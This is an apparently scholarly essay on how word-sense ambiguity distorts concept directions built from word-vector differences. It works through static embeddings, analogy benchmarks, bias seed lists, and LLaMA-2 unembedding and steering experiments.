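Unintended senses sometimes cancel in the subtraction if both words share them. "King" and "queen" are both chess pieces and both playing cards. If the chess sense has the same weight in both words, the difference keeps only what distinguishes a chess queen from a chess king. The queen bee and the rock band Queen have no counterpart in "king", so those senses stay in full. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, give the band as a reason why "queen" appears in many contexts where "king" does not.

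### "Right" minus "left"

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Let c, u, m and n be perpendicular vectors of length one, where m points towards the "correct" sense of "right" and n towards "left" as the past tense of "leave". Suppose that "right" refers to a side with a weight of 0.5 and "left" with a weight of 0.6:

right = 0.5(c + u) + 0.5√2·m

left = 0.6(c − u) + 0.4√2·n

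The factor √2 makes each unintended sense as long as the intended ones. The difference is

right − left = −0.1c + 1.1u + 0.71m − 0.57n.

The squares of the four coefficients are 0.01, 1.21, 0.50 and 0.32, which add up to 2.04. The wanted part therefore accounts for 59% of the squared length, and the cosine between the difference and u is 1.1/√2.04 = 0.77. Almost all of the contamination comes from the unintended senses, because the shared content has similar weights in the two words (0.5 and 0.6) and nearly cancels.

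Even with a cosine of 0.77, using the difference as a scale can place "correct" exactly as far to the right as "rightward". Suppose these two unambiguous words have the vectors √2·m for "correct" and c + u for "rightward". The inner product with the difference is √2 × 0.71 = 1 for "correct" and −0.1 + 1.1 = 1 for "rightward".

The example understates the distortion in one respect. With c and u equally long, the intended senses of "right" and "left" are perpendicular, whereas the two words of a typical pair have similar contexts and hence similar vectors. If the intended senses had a cosine of 0.7, c would be about 2.4 times as long as u. With the same weights, and with the unintended senses again as long as the intended ones, the cosine between the difference and u would fall to 0.55. It would fall because subtracting two similar senses leaves only a short u, while the contamination doesn't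 shrink with it.

The weighted sum also doesn't require the sense vectors to be perpendicular, as Svozil notes. If the two unintended senses resembled each other, they would partly cancel. In the original example, a cosine of 0.5 between m and n would raise the cosine with u from 0.77 to 0.86.

How much weight a rare sense gets is unsettled, and it matters here. If each word in a pair has an unintended sense that makes up 10% of its uses, weights proportional to frequency (0.9 and 0.1) give a difference with a cosine of 0.99 with u, an error small enough to ignore for almost any use. With the logarithmic weights that Arora and colleagues measured in 2016, about 1 and 0.52, the cosine is 0.89. The higher figure is probably more accurate for such a pair, because trained vectors behaved more like sums weighted by each sense's share of uses in the study of Wikipedia links by Yaghoobzadeh and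 colleagues. A rare unintended sense may therefore be harmless in one pair, but a common one, like that of "right", is not.

### Averaging over many pairs

Researchers rarely rely on one pair. Suppose a list has n pairs, each with the same wanted part as in the example and contamination of the same size. The ratio of squared contamination to the squared wanted part is 0.83/1.21 = 0.69. If the contamination in each pair is perpendicular to that in every other, averaging divides this ratio by n, and the cosine between the mean difference and u is

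1/√(1 + 0.69/n).

For ten pairs with independent contamination, the cosine is 0.97. If the contamination is identical in all the pairs, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the cosine stays at 0.77 however many pairs we average. If a share k of the squared contamination is common to all pairs and the rest is independent, we replace 0.69/n with 0.69[k + (1 − k)/n].

| | No contamination in common | Half in common | All in common |
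|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with u, 1 pair | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Cosine with u, 3 pairs | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Cosine with u, 10 pairs | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Cosine with u, 30 pairs | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Cosine between the differences of any two pairs | 0.59 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Researchers who don't know u can compute only the bottom row, which measures how well the pairs agree with one another, so they often check that. In this table, the list whose pairs agree most has the worst mean. Strong agreement shows that the differences have something in common, but that may include much more than the concept.

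Nor does careful pairing protect the mean. The mean of the differences is always equal to the difference of the means,

(1/n) Σᵢ (v_aᵢ − v_bᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ v_aᵢ − (1/n) Σᵢ v_bᵢ,

so we could match "king" with "aunt" and "uncle" with "queen" and get the same direction. The pairing affects how well the individual differences agree. To remove contamination from the mean itself, one has to change the words or their vectors.

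### The English "-s"

Pairs like ("work", "works"), which fit a list of third-person verbs as well as a list of plurals, have contamination of the repeated kind. Let the verb make up a share q of the uses of "work" and a share q′ of the uses of "works". Write V and N for the sense vectors of "work" as a verb and as a noun, t for the step from a plain verb to its third-person form, and p for the step from singular to plural. With weights proportional to frequency,

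work = qV + (1 − q)N

works = q′(V + t) + (1 − q′)(N + p)

works − work = q′t + (1 − q′)p + (q′ − q)(V − N).

The difference mixes two grammatical concepts, t and p, in proportions that depend on how often "works" is a verb. If the two forms are used as verbs in different proportions, the difference also includes a component along the verb–noun direction.

Suppose that t and p are perpendicular and equally long, and that every word on the list is a verb in half its uses, with or without the "-s". All the differences are then identical, and their mean has a cosine of 0.71 with both the third-person and plural directions. If only 30% of uses are verbs, the cosine is 0.39 with the third-person direction and 0.92 with the plural direction. The researcher may well have labeled the list "third person", and the pairs would agree perfectly, but the direction would mostly represent the plural.

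One can avoid this by choosing verbs that are never nouns, such as "accept". Other ambiguities leave fewer words to choose from. Regular English verbs use the same form for the past tense ("she followed") and the participle ("she was followed"), so a list of word pairs can separate the two only if it uses irregular verbs such as "know", whose past tense "knew" differs from its participle "known".

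Vylomova and colleagues give the clearest evidence on the "-s" ending from trained vectors. They collected 12,458 word pairs for 15 relations, computed each pair's difference vector, and clustered the differences without using the relation labels. With word2vec vectors trained on 100 billion words of news, about 90% of the pairs for third-person verbs fell into a single cluster. Most of the errors were pairs containing a word with more than one part of speech, such as ("study", "studies"), ("run", "runs") and ("like", "likes"). The algorithm tended to group these with verb-to-noun pairs, such as ("approve", "approval").

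The decomposition predicts this kind of error if "studies" is more often a noun than "study" is, because (q′ − q)(V − N) then points from verb to noun. Vylomova and colleagues observed that the ambiguity made these differences longer than usual for third-person pairs. Adding a component roughly perpendicular to the rest of the difference would lengthen it.

So ambiguous pairs can show up as outliers, but here they stood out because they were a minority on a list of mostly clean pairs. On a list made up largely of words like "work", the ambiguous pairs would form the main cluster, and ("accept", "accepts") might be the outlier. Being in the single large cluster also doesn't prove that a pair is clean, because a pair with a small share of noun uses could still fall in it.

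In other pairs, an unintended sense determined nearly the whole difference. The noun "saw" is much rarer than the past tense of "see", and the algorithm put ("utensil", "saw") in the cluster for past-tense verbs, although "utensil" isn't a verb. Here the intended sense has such a low weight that αs_a is a minor part of the vector. Something similar seems to have happened with pairs related by the prefix "re-", many of which a trained classifier also missed. Vylomova and colleagues attribute this to the words' dominant uses. News about trade unions shapes the vector for "union", while "reunion" mostly occurs in texts about social gatherings, so the difference between the two has little to do with doing something again.

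When tested on random word pairs, the same classifiers accepted some unrelated ones. They took ("have", "works") for a plain verb and its third-person form, and ("turn", "took") for a present and a past tense. This fits the observation that the mean difference doesn't depend on how the words are paired. A direction estimated from many pairs describes the step from one class of words to another, and "have" and "works" belong to the right classes. If the classes are mixtures of nouns and verbs, the direction describes the step between those mixtures.

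### Analogy tests

Most experiments on difference vectors use analogies. A program answers "a is to b as c is to what?" by computing v_c + v_b − v_a and picking the word, other than a, b and c, whose vector is closest to the result.

*Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) points out that an older analogy test from Google contains pairs such as ("walk", "walks"), in which both words can be nouns or verbs. The paper introduces another test, BATS, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The grammatical relations in BATS exclude every word that WordNet lists under more than one part of speech. The relations that concern meaning keep such words, since WordNet lists even "dog" and "cat" as verbs. Without them, a list of animals would consist mostly of rare words like "aardvark", and rare words lower accuracy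 for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

The lists of third-person verbs and regular noun plurals both exclude words that are obviously ambiguous between noun and verb, but the questions were still not easy. Vectors built from word counts, with 1,000 dimensions, answered at most 39% of the questions about third-person verbs, whatever the size of the context window, compared with 71% for regular noun plurals. Noun-verb ambiguity can therefore hardly be the main reason for the difference.

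Drozd and colleagues used BATS to compare the usual method, which takes the difference from a single pair, with averaging the differences over all the pairs of a relation except the two they were testing. They expected a single pair to be sensitive to the peculiarities of its words, including differences in their "polysemy networks". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Relations in BATS | GloVe, one pair | GloVe, averaged | Skip-gram, one pair | Skip-gram, averaged |
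|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world ("Athens", "Greece") | 31.5 | 44.8 | 26.5 | 34.6 |
| Dictionary relations ("sofa", "couch") | 10.9 | 13.0 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Inflection ("follow", "follows") | 59.9 | 68.8 | 61.0 | 69.8 |
| Word formation ("create", "recreate") | 10.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 15.2 |

Averaging helped in every row, so some of the error in a single difference is specific to the pair. Over all the relations, GloVe's accuracy rose from 28.1% to 34.4%. If contamination were independent across pairs and of the size in the "right" and "left" example, the mean over 48 pairs would have a cosine of 0.99 with the concept direction. GloVe still got almost two thirds of the questions wrong, so either those errors have some other cause or the contamination is not independent, and both are likely. Even with a perfect direction, the correct answer has to be the nearest word to v_c plus that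 direction, and averaging over other pairs does not remove the unintended senses of c or of the correct answer. Some relations may also have no common direction.

In a further test with Russian noun cases, Drozd and colleagues varied the number of training pairs. Accuracy leveled off at about 50 pairs on average. Independent errors should have nearly vanished by then, so more pairs of the same kind would not remove the remaining errors.

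They also classified the answers for four relations by hand. For pairs of a member and its group, the single-pair method made mistakes due to polysemy in 8.49% of cases. For example, when asked what is to a fish as a murder is to a crow, it returned "killing" instead of the expected "school", evidently because the difference between "murder" and "crow" reflected the killing sense of "murder" much more than the flock sense. Given a lion and its pride, it returned "ambition" for a bird.

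For the other three relations, such mistakes made up between 0% and 1.67% of the answers. For members and groups, a much more common mistake, at 44%, was to give another form of a word in the question, such as "birds" for "bird". The counts of polysemy mistakes are a lower limit on the effect of ambiguity, because the annotators could recognize these mistakes only when the unintended sense itself appeared as the answer. If ambiguity shifts the result only slightly, so that "birds" comes out closer than "flock", the answer looks like another kind of mistake.

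Analogy accuracy is a poor measure of a direction. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (2017) argues that the analogy method depends on how similar the words were to begin with. Drozd and colleagues cite an experiment in which the nearest neighbor of the singular noun was the correct plural in 70% of cases, without using a difference vector. In the same experiment, accuracy dropped to about zero when the program was allowed to answer with one of the three given words. A program could therefore answer many such questions correctly using a badly contaminated difference vector, or incorrectly using a clean one.

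Other researchers have acknowledged the problem without measuring it. *HmBlogs* (2021), which presents a large collection of Persian text and an analogy test, draws the test's word pairs from a dictionary of senses and warns that a vector may represent only a word's dominant sense, while a question may be about a rare one. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) models mathematically how analogies arise from word counts, but notes that the model leaves out the complication of words like "bank". *Evaluation of taxonomic and neural embedding methods for calculating semantic similarity* (2022) comes closest to a measurement. It reports that, on a set of verbs, word vectors predicted similarity more accurately when the words had fewer senses. However, senses that distort the similarity between two vectors may still cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other.

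### Scales made from antonyms

Psychologists have used difference vectors to measure how people think of things. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, built 17 scales in GloVe space for properties such as size, danger and wetness. For size, they averaged the nine differences between "large", "big" and "huge" at one end and "small", "little" and "tiny" at the other. They then projected the vectors of animals, cities, sports and other things onto the scales and compared the results with people's ratings. Across 52 combinations of a category and a property, the median correlation was 0.47. The correlations ranged from 0.94 for the gender of first names to −0.15 for how expensive cities are.

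The subtraction helped. When Grand and colleagues used only the words at the upper end of each scale, the median correlation fell to 0.18, and with only the words at the lower end it was zero. The words at the two ends share much content unrelated to a thing's position on the scale, and subtracting one end from the other removes enough of it to be useful.

Grand and colleagues averaged nine differences so that no single choice of antonyms would have too much influence, and the differences did vary. The cosine between one of them and the mean of the other eight was 0.533 on average, compared with 0.095 for differences from different scales. They conclude that differences within a scale are not strongly aligned, but are more aligned than differences across scales.

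Even 0.533 probably overstates how well the nine differences agree, because they are made from only six words. "Large" minus "small" shares a word with four of the other eight. If all six words had perpendicular vectors of equal length, there would be no size direction, but each difference would still have a cosine of 0.43 with the mean of the rest. The baseline of 0.095 is therefore too low, since it comes from differences on separate scales, which don't share words. For the same reason, the nine differences average out the peculiarities of individual words only as well as three pairs with no words in common. In the table for the "right" and "left" example, three pairs with independent contamination reached a cosine of 0.90.

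Some of the disagreement within scales may come from ambiguity. "Little" often refers to quantity, as in "little money", and "safe", at the lower end of the danger scale, can also mean a steel box for valuables. But near-synonyms also differ in other ways, such as style and what people use them for, and the cosines don't separate these causes.

The effect of this contamination also depends on what is being ranked. If the steel-box sense of "safe" affects the danger scale, a ranking of animals will hardly suffer, since animals differ little in how closely they resemble a steel box, but a ranking of household objects might. This may be one reason a single scale can do well on one category and badly on another, as the intelligence scale did. A scale built from "black" and "white" has a similar problem because both words can refer to color or ethnicity. This led Engler, Sikdar and colleagues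 (2023), in *SensePOLAR*, to build scales from opposite senses instead of words.

### Seed words in bias measurement

To look for social bias in a body of text, researchers often train word vectors on it and compute a direction from two lists of *seed words*, such as female and male words. They then check whether other words, such as unpleasant ones, lie closer to one end. If the direction is contaminated, they could draw a false conclusion about a group of people. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 widely cited papers and tested many of them on New York Times articles, Wikipedia and online book reviews.

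Antoniak and Mimno compared six lists of female words by how close their vectors lay to a vector for unpleasantness. The lists gave consistent results in reviews of romance novels but varied widely in reviews of history books and biographies. A scholar asking whether reviewers of one genre write about women more negatively could therefore reach different conclusions with different lists. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the experiments without the original code and again found large differences between the female lists.

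Several of the seeds are ambiguous. Antoniak and Mimno converted all text to lowercase, as many researchers do, which turns some names into ordinary words. One list of names associated with white Americans includes "chip", "frank", "amber", "crystal" and "heather", and the matching list for Black Americans includes "ebony", "jasmine" and "kenya". Another study used "white" itself as a seed for an ethnic group, and its vector must also represent the color. Seven of the 18 papers took seeds from earlier papers, so an ambiguous seed can spread from one study to another.

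Because "amber", "crystal" and "ebony" are all materials, part of their contamination may repeat from word to word. That part would largely cancel if both lists had the same number of words for materials, with equal weights, but nobody seems to have checked whether it does. Antoniak and Mimno cite earlier findings that the frequency and part of speech of the seeds affect the results, but their experiments don't separate ambiguous seeds from others.

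Antoniak and Mimno found that high agreement among difference vectors doesn't always mean the word pairs are good. For one of the two methods they tested, they put the difference vectors of all the pairs together and computed the *first principal component*, roughly the single direction that best fits all the differences. The percentage of the variance that this direction explains measures agreement. For ten pairs such as ("she", "he") and ("woman", "man"), one direction explained much more than any other, and shuffling the pairing removed that dominance, as one would hope. For words about social class, however, the shuffled pairs yielded a direction that explained *more* of the variance than sensible pairs such as ("richest", "poorest"), so choosing by explained variance alone would select the wrong pairing. Van der Togt and colleagues also found cases in which the shuffled pairs scored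 higher.

Even the well-behaved gender direction captured a lot besides gender. In the New York Times articles from spring 2016, the words at the male end included "his" and "himself", but also "baseball", "pitching" and "syndergaard", the surname of a pitcher for the New York Mets. This can happen without any ambiguous words. If a newspaper prints many sports reports about men, the vectors for "he", "his" and "himself" all pick up an association with baseball, so it appears in pair after pair. An experiment on ambiguity therefore has to separate the effects of ambiguity from this sort of association, which would remain even if someone labeled every word in the text with its sense.

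Antoniak and Mimno also generated artificial seed lists of nouns with similar frequencies, and found that the more similar the two lists were, the less variance the first component explained (r = −0.67). Van der Togt and colleagues found the same trend in Wikipedia and the New York Times, but hardly any in the book reviews. The decomposition suggests an explanation for the trend. If the intended senses at the two ends are much alike, u is short, and the peculiarities of individual words make up more of each difference. Ambiguous seeds should therefore distort the direction most where the two groups of words differ least, for example with two lists of first names.

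### A direct comparison

None of these studies compares ambiguous with unambiguous word pairs for the same concept, so it is still unknown how much ambiguity distorts a concept direction in static embeddings. A slightly modified version of Arora and colleagues' merging experiment could provide this comparison.

An experimenter could start with verbs from BATS that are never nouns and nouns from BATS that are never verbs, and estimate the third-person direction from half of the verb pairs. They would then make the other verbs ambiguous by replacing, for example, "follow" and "student" throughout the text with one artificial word, and "follows" and "students" with another. The artificial words would imitate "work" and "works", but the experimenter would know exactly how often each one is a verb. For comparison, they would also merge the same verbs with random, unrelated words as frequent as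 the nouns. After training vectors for all the artificial words, they would compute the mean difference for each set of merged pairs and its cosine with the direction from the unchanged verbs.

If the weighted sum is right, the cosine for the list with random partners should approach 1 as the list grows. The cosine for the list with noun partners should level off well below that, at around 0.7 if nouns and verbs are equally frequent and the two grammatical steps are perpendicular and equally long. The differences on the noun list should still agree with one another better than those on the random list. Varying the frequency of the nouns would show how much weight a rare sense has in a difference vector, which tests on single words have not settled.

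Artificial words can't show how much contamination there is in the lists people actually use. Measuring it would require comparing real pairs like ("work", "works") with unambiguous pairs of the same frequency, because common words tend to have more senses and better-trained vectors. The two lists should be equally long, and their verbs should come from similar subjects, so that sources such as sports reports affect both equally. One would then measure the cosine between each list's direction and two others: the third-person direction from a separate set of unambiguous verbs, and the plural direction from unambiguous nouns. If the ambiguous list's direction were no further from the third-person direction and no closer to the plural direction than the unambiguous list's, the "-s" problem would exist but be too small to matter in practice.

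## Ambiguity in unembedding vectors

Context can separate the senses of "bank" in hidden states, but the word's unembedding vector is the same for every text, as *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) notes.

The weighted sums found in word2vec and GloVe may not hold for unembedding vectors, because a language model is trained on a different task. But we can work out what training on that task implies for the vector of a token with two senses.

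### What training asks of one vector

Suppose a model had separate tokens for two senses of "bank", with unembedding vectors γ₁ and γ₂. We now merge them into one token with the vector γ and leave everything else unchanged. In any text, the merged token should be as probable as the two old tokens together. The softmax divisor is the same before and after, so

exp(λ·γ) = exp(λ·γ₁) + exp(λ·γ₂)

should hold for every context vector λ. Taking logarithms gives

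λ·γ = log[exp(λ·γ₁) + exp(λ·γ₂)].

The left side of the equation is linear in λ, but the right side is curved. If we move λ in equal steps from a context about lending to one about rivers, the left side changes by the same amount at each step, while the right side can fall and then rise. So no single vector can satisfy the equation in every context unless the ratio between the probabilities of the two senses never changes.

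An approximate solution exists if the two senses rarely fit the same context. Where only the lender fits, the second exponential is negligible and γ has to give the logit λ·γ₁. Where only the riverside fits, it has to give λ·γ₂. The plain sum

γ ≈ γ₁ + γ₂

does both, provided that the sense that doesn't fit adds about zero to the logit.

A logit of zero is only meaningful relative to an origin, because adding the same vector to every token's unembedding vector changes no probability. Such a shift would add the vector once to γ but twice to γ₁ + γ₂, so we must measure all three vectors from a common origin, chosen so that a typical unrelated token has a logit of zero. The table uses made-up logits for a word used in its first sense 90% of the time. It compares the exact target with the plain sum and with a frequency-weighted average.

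| Context | Logit of sense 1 | Logit of sense 2 | Exact target | Plain sum | 0.9/0.1 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sense 1 fits | 10 | 0 | 10.0 | 10 | 9 |
| Only sense 2 fits | 0 | 10 | 10.0 | 10 | 1 |
| Neither fits | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Both fit | 10 | 10 | 10.7 | 20 | 10 |
| Sense 1 fits, sense 2 is less likely than an unrelated word | 10 | −5 | 10.0 | 5 | 8.5 |

The second row shows the problem with averaging. With a logit of 1 instead of 10, the model would make the word about 8,000 times too improbable whenever the context called for the rarer sense, and training penalizes that heavily. The frequency of a sense determines how many contexts call for it, but not how probable the word should be in each of them. A rare sense may therefore keep its full strength in an unembedding vector, whereas in a static embedding its weight seems to be closer to its share of the word's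 uses.

The last two rows show that the plain sum fails when both senses fit the context, making the word about 11,000 times too probable. If this happens even occasionally, training will pull the vector away from the sum. It probably does happen, because a model that reads from left to right has to predict the next word after "She walked down to the" before the text mentions a loan or a canoe. When the vector has to compromise between senses, frequency matters again, because the contexts of the more frequent sense contribute more to the total error.

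This is a derivation, and no one appears to have published measurements of the weights in a transformer's unembedding vectors. The derivation also treats the context vectors as fixed, although training adjusts them too. Training could give contexts about lending and contexts about rivers a shared component, and the vector γ for "bank" could align partly with it. That part of γ would then represent the token rather than either sense.

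Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Kernelized Bayesian Softmax for Text Generation*, expect something different. They argue that the single vector of an ambiguous word converges to the mean of its clusters of context vectors, and may end up far from all of them. This is a fair description of how training starts. For each position in the training text, the gradient moves γ by a multiple of

[1 if the token comes next, otherwise 0, minus P(token | x)] λ(x).

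At first the predicted probabilities are tiny everywhere, so the updates add up to roughly the sum of the context vectors where the word occurs, and a sense with nine times as many contexts contributes about nine times as much. Once the model predicts "bank" at the right rate in contexts about lending, the updates from those contexts cancel, however many there are. The contexts about rivers keep changing the vector until the rate is right there too. Miao and colleagues use similar reasoning to show that, if a word has two output vectors, the second will move to the cluster of contexts that the first doesn't yet cover.

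When a word's two senses are equally common, the mean and the sum point in the same direction and differ only in length. Telling the two accounts apart requires words whose senses are not equally common.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Miao and colleagues plotted context vectors for "monitor" and found one cluster for the verb and another for the noun, with an outlier from the name "Christian Science Monitor". The plain sum requires well-separated clusters like these, but the vectors came from BERT, which uses the words on both sides of a position. The clusters would probably overlap more in a model that uses only the preceding text.

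They also found that allowing only one vector per word lowered a translation system's BLEU score (a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations) from 27.28 to 26.80. If single vectors were far from all their clusters, the system would probably predict ambiguous words badly and the drop would be larger. But the rest of the network was trained along with the single vectors and may have compensated for them.

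A direct test would take little compute. One could treat two unambiguous tokens in a trained model as one and fit a single new unembedding vector for the merged token, with the rest of the model frozen. Expressing the new vector as a combination of the two old ones would give their weights. Repeating this with fewer and fewer contexts for one of the tokens would show whether its weight stays near 1 or falls with its frequency.

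### Two uses of the difference

Even with contamination, the difference between the vectors of the two tokens in a pair gives the exact log odds between them in every text. It therefore needs no correction when used only to determine which of the two tokens the model assigns a higher probability.

Researchers may use the difference to score other words, to decide whether a text is about the right-hand side, or to steer the model. For these uses, the difference has to represent the concept, so the unintended senses are errors.

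If the plain sum is right, these errors are larger than in static embeddings. In the earlier example, each word in the pair had an unintended sense that made up 10% of its uses, and weighting the senses by frequency gave a cosine of 0.99 with the concept direction. With both senses at full strength, the cosine is 0.71, whether the unintended sense makes up 1% of the uses or 50%. The only improvement is that the content shared by the two intended senses now cancels completely, because it has the same weight in both words.

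The pair ("work", "works") becomes simpler too. If "work" is the sum of its verb and noun senses, and "works" is the sum of the third-person verb and the plural noun, their difference is the third-person step plus the plural step, with equal weight on each. In a static embedding, the weights depend on how often people use "works" as a verb.

Steering adds a complication. To steer with a difference d, Park and colleagues multiply it by the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors and add a multiple α of the result to the context vector. This changes the logit of every token y in the vocabulary by

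α dᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ(y).

If d is the unembedding vector of "right" minus that of "left", and it contains the sense "correct", then steering towards the right also raises the logits of "correct", "accurate" and "true", whatever the text is about.

The inverse covariance can make this worse, because it gives more weight to directions in which the vocabulary varies little. Suppose the vocabulary has a variance of 4 along the concept direction and 1 along an unintended direction, and d has components of 2 and 1 along these directions. The unintended direction then makes up 20% of the squared length of d. Multiplying d by the inverse covariance changes the components to 0.5 and 1, which raises that share to 80%. The effect on the logits is less dramatic, since tokens differ less along the unintended direction. Adding d itself would shift a typical token's logit four times as much through the concept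 as through the unintended sense, while adding the multiplied vector would shift it equally through both. If the unintended direction had the larger variance, the multiplication would help.

### The experiments on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested their theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which has 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 dimensions. They estimated directions for 27 concepts. Most of the word pairs came from BATS, the analogy test that Drozd and colleagues also used. ChatGPT-4 supplied the pairs for eight concepts, including the four that translate from one language to another.

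Only words that are single tokens have an unembedding vector, so Park and colleagues had to leave out the rest. They could not use "princess", for example, because the tokenizer splits it into "prin" and "cess". The final lists ranged from 4 pairs for pronoun⇒possessive (such as "he" and "his") to 63 for noun⇒plural, with 11 for male⇒female. The restriction also favors ambiguous words, because tokenizers keep common words whole and common words tend to have more senses.

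Averaging also removes less of the contamination when the list of word pairs is short. If every pair had a cosine of 0.71 with the concept direction and the contamination differed from pair to pair, the mean of 63 pairs would have a cosine of 0.99 with that direction, compared with 0.96 for 11 pairs and 0.89 for 4.

In the main test, which used *leave-one-out* projections, Park and colleagues computed the concept direction for each pair from all the other pairs and measured how far the pair's own difference extended along it, using the causal inner product. For comparison, they did the same with the differences between 100,000 random pairs of tokens. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs' differences extended clearly further along the direction than the random ones. The exception was thing⇒part, which had 13 pairs such as ("bus", "seats").

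Ambiguity is probably not the reason for that failure, although "seats" can be a verb. Since the pairing doesn't affect the mean, a direction needs two groups of words that differ in some consistent way. The parts of things have little in common with one another. Colors have more in common, and thing⇒color passed, with pairs such as ("ant", "black"). Repeated colors may also have helped it pass. The list had 21 things, and there are hardly that many common color words, so some colors must have appeared in several pairs. When the test left out one pair with "black", the mean may still have included the same vector from another pair.

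Contamination that repeats from pair to pair passes this test as easily as the concept itself.

In the steering experiment, Park and colleagues took 15 texts that LLaMA-2 would continue with "king", such as "Long live the", and added the male⇒female vector in increasing amounts. The log odds of "queen" over "king" rose and those of "King" over "king" hardly changed, as the theory predicts. However, the 15 texts are weaker evidence than 15 independent tests would be. Logits are linear in the context vector, so adding a fixed vector changes the log odds of two given tokens by the same amount in every text.

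The lists of the most probable next words are more informative, because they cover the whole vocabulary. After "Long live the", the top five at the highest strength were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", they included "woman", "queen", "her" and "female". Neither list contains words related to queen bees or the rock band Queen. However, gender is one of the easier concepts, and words for insects would have needed a large increase in probability to reach the top of the list in a text about monarchs. A harder test would be to steer with left⇒right after "Yes, your answer is" and measure how the probability of "correct" changes.

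### Tokens inside other words

Park and colleagues describe one source of ambiguity that they couldn't remove. The French words "bas" ("down") and "est", which they translate as "east", are tokens in LLaMA-2, but the tokenizer also uses them to build English words such as "basalt", "basil" and "basin", or "estuary" and "estrogen". They could drop a word that the tokenizer splits, but they write that the problem of tokens shared between words "cannot be handled" and "gives a lot of noise" to their results.

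Such fragments seem to be a particularly bad case under the log-sum-exp argument. The French word "bas" and the beginning of "basalt" occur in contexts that hardly overlap, since one set is in French and the other in English, so a single vector can hold both uses at full strength. "Basalt" may be rare in the training text, but that alone would not remove it from the vector.

"Noise" may also understate the problem. For a direction such as English⇒French, the unintended use of a French token is often as the beginning of an English word. The French side of many pairs would then be partly English, and averaging wouldn't remove this shared error. It is unknown how many of the 46 pairs are affected, but one could easily find out by counting how often each token continues into a longer word in a large text. One could then drop the worst cases and check whether the direction changes.

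### Overlap between grammatical concepts

Park and colleagues also computed the causal inner product for each pair of their 27 directions. Most values were near zero, as the theory predicts for causally separable concepts. The largest exceptions formed two blocks, one among the ten concepts that involve verbs and another among the four language pairs.

Ambiguous forms, most obviously those ending in "-s", could have produced some of this overlap. If a fifth of the pairs on the third-person list were also noun plurals, and a fifth of those on the plural list were also third-person verbs, the plain sum would give the two directions a cosine of about 0.38, even if the two grammatical steps were perpendicular.

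The conjecture looks weak for these lists. Both come from BATS, whose part-of-speech filter should exclude pairs like ("work", "works"). Park and colleagues also don't mention an overlap between third-person verbs and plurals when they discuss the overlaps. The conjecture is more plausible for lists without such a filter.

The verb block has a simpler explanation. Six of its ten concepts link the same four verb forms, as in "add", "adds", "adding" and "added". The steps from "add" to "adds" and from "add" to "added" both subtract the vector for "add". If the average vectors for the four forms were all equally far apart, any two of these concepts that share a form would have an inner product of 0.5 in absolute value. The theory doesn't predict zero here anyway, because a verb can't take two endings at once, so the concepts aren't causally separable.

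The BATS filter still leaves one ambiguity. Regular past tenses such as "accepted" are also past participles, and the 47 verb⇒past pairs must include many of them.

Another overlap comes from the choice of pairs. The capitalization direction had a noticeable inner product with three of the four language directions, which Park and colleagues attribute to the different capitalization rules of English, German, French and Spanish. In their pairs ("April", "avril"), ("ami", "Freund") and ("Arbeit", "trabajo"), both the language and the capitalization change. The difference between two words' vectors can therefore contain something unintended even if neither word has a second sense.

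### Near-perpendicular directions

A large inner product between two concepts that should be separate is thus a useful warning that at least one of their directions may be distorted. Lee and colleagues cautioned against treating a small inner product as proof that both directions are clean, and a calculation shows that it is only weak evidence.

Take k tokens in d dimensions, subtract their mean, and rescale them with the inverse covariance. The matrix of all their inner products is now a multiple of a projection matrix, and in a projection matrix the squares in each row add up to the diagonal entry. If the rescaled tokens are about equally long, it follows that the mean squared cosine between two different tokens is about

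1/d − 1/k.

For LLaMA-2, with d = 4,096 and k = 32,000, the typical cosine is therefore about 0.015. This holds whatever the vectors represent, even if they are random. If there were as many dimensions as tokens, all token vectors would be practically perpendicular. Individual pairs of related words can still have large cosines, but two directions made from unrelated words will be nearly perpendicular by default.

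Training may also make concept directions nearly perpendicular. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) simulated a simplified language whose "tokens" are combinations of three to seven yes-or-no concepts. Given enough dimensions, the model learned nearly perpendicular directions even for concepts that depended on one another. They measured this with the ordinary inner product, so the rescaling can't explain the result. Their theory also assumes that each token determines the value of every concept, which rules out ambiguous tokens, and they acknowledge that this assumption may fail in real models.

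A concept direction contaminated by an unintended word sense can easily be perpendicular to the directions of unrelated concepts. Suppose the difference between "right" and "left" contains a large component for "correct". This component has nothing to do with the language of a text, so the contaminated direction is as perpendicular to English⇒French as a clean one would be. None of the 27 concepts would reveal the problem. Detecting it would require comparing left⇒right with a direction for the unintended sense, such as wrong⇒correct computed from other words.

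Most of the dispute is about a later extension of the theory. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) give vectors to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal", and test them on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 WordNet concepts. They predict that the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from "animal" to "bird", is perpendicular to the vector for the general concept.

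Invented categories of unrelated words, such as "spoon", "Tuesday" and "gravel", can also pass this test. If the parent p is the average of n perpendicular unit vectors, and the child c is the average of any m of them, then p·p and c·p both equal 1/n, so (c − p)·p = 0. Actual token vectors are only nearly perpendicular, and the paper's estimator is more elaborate than an average, but the example shows that nested word lists can produce the predicted pattern without any hierarchy in the model.

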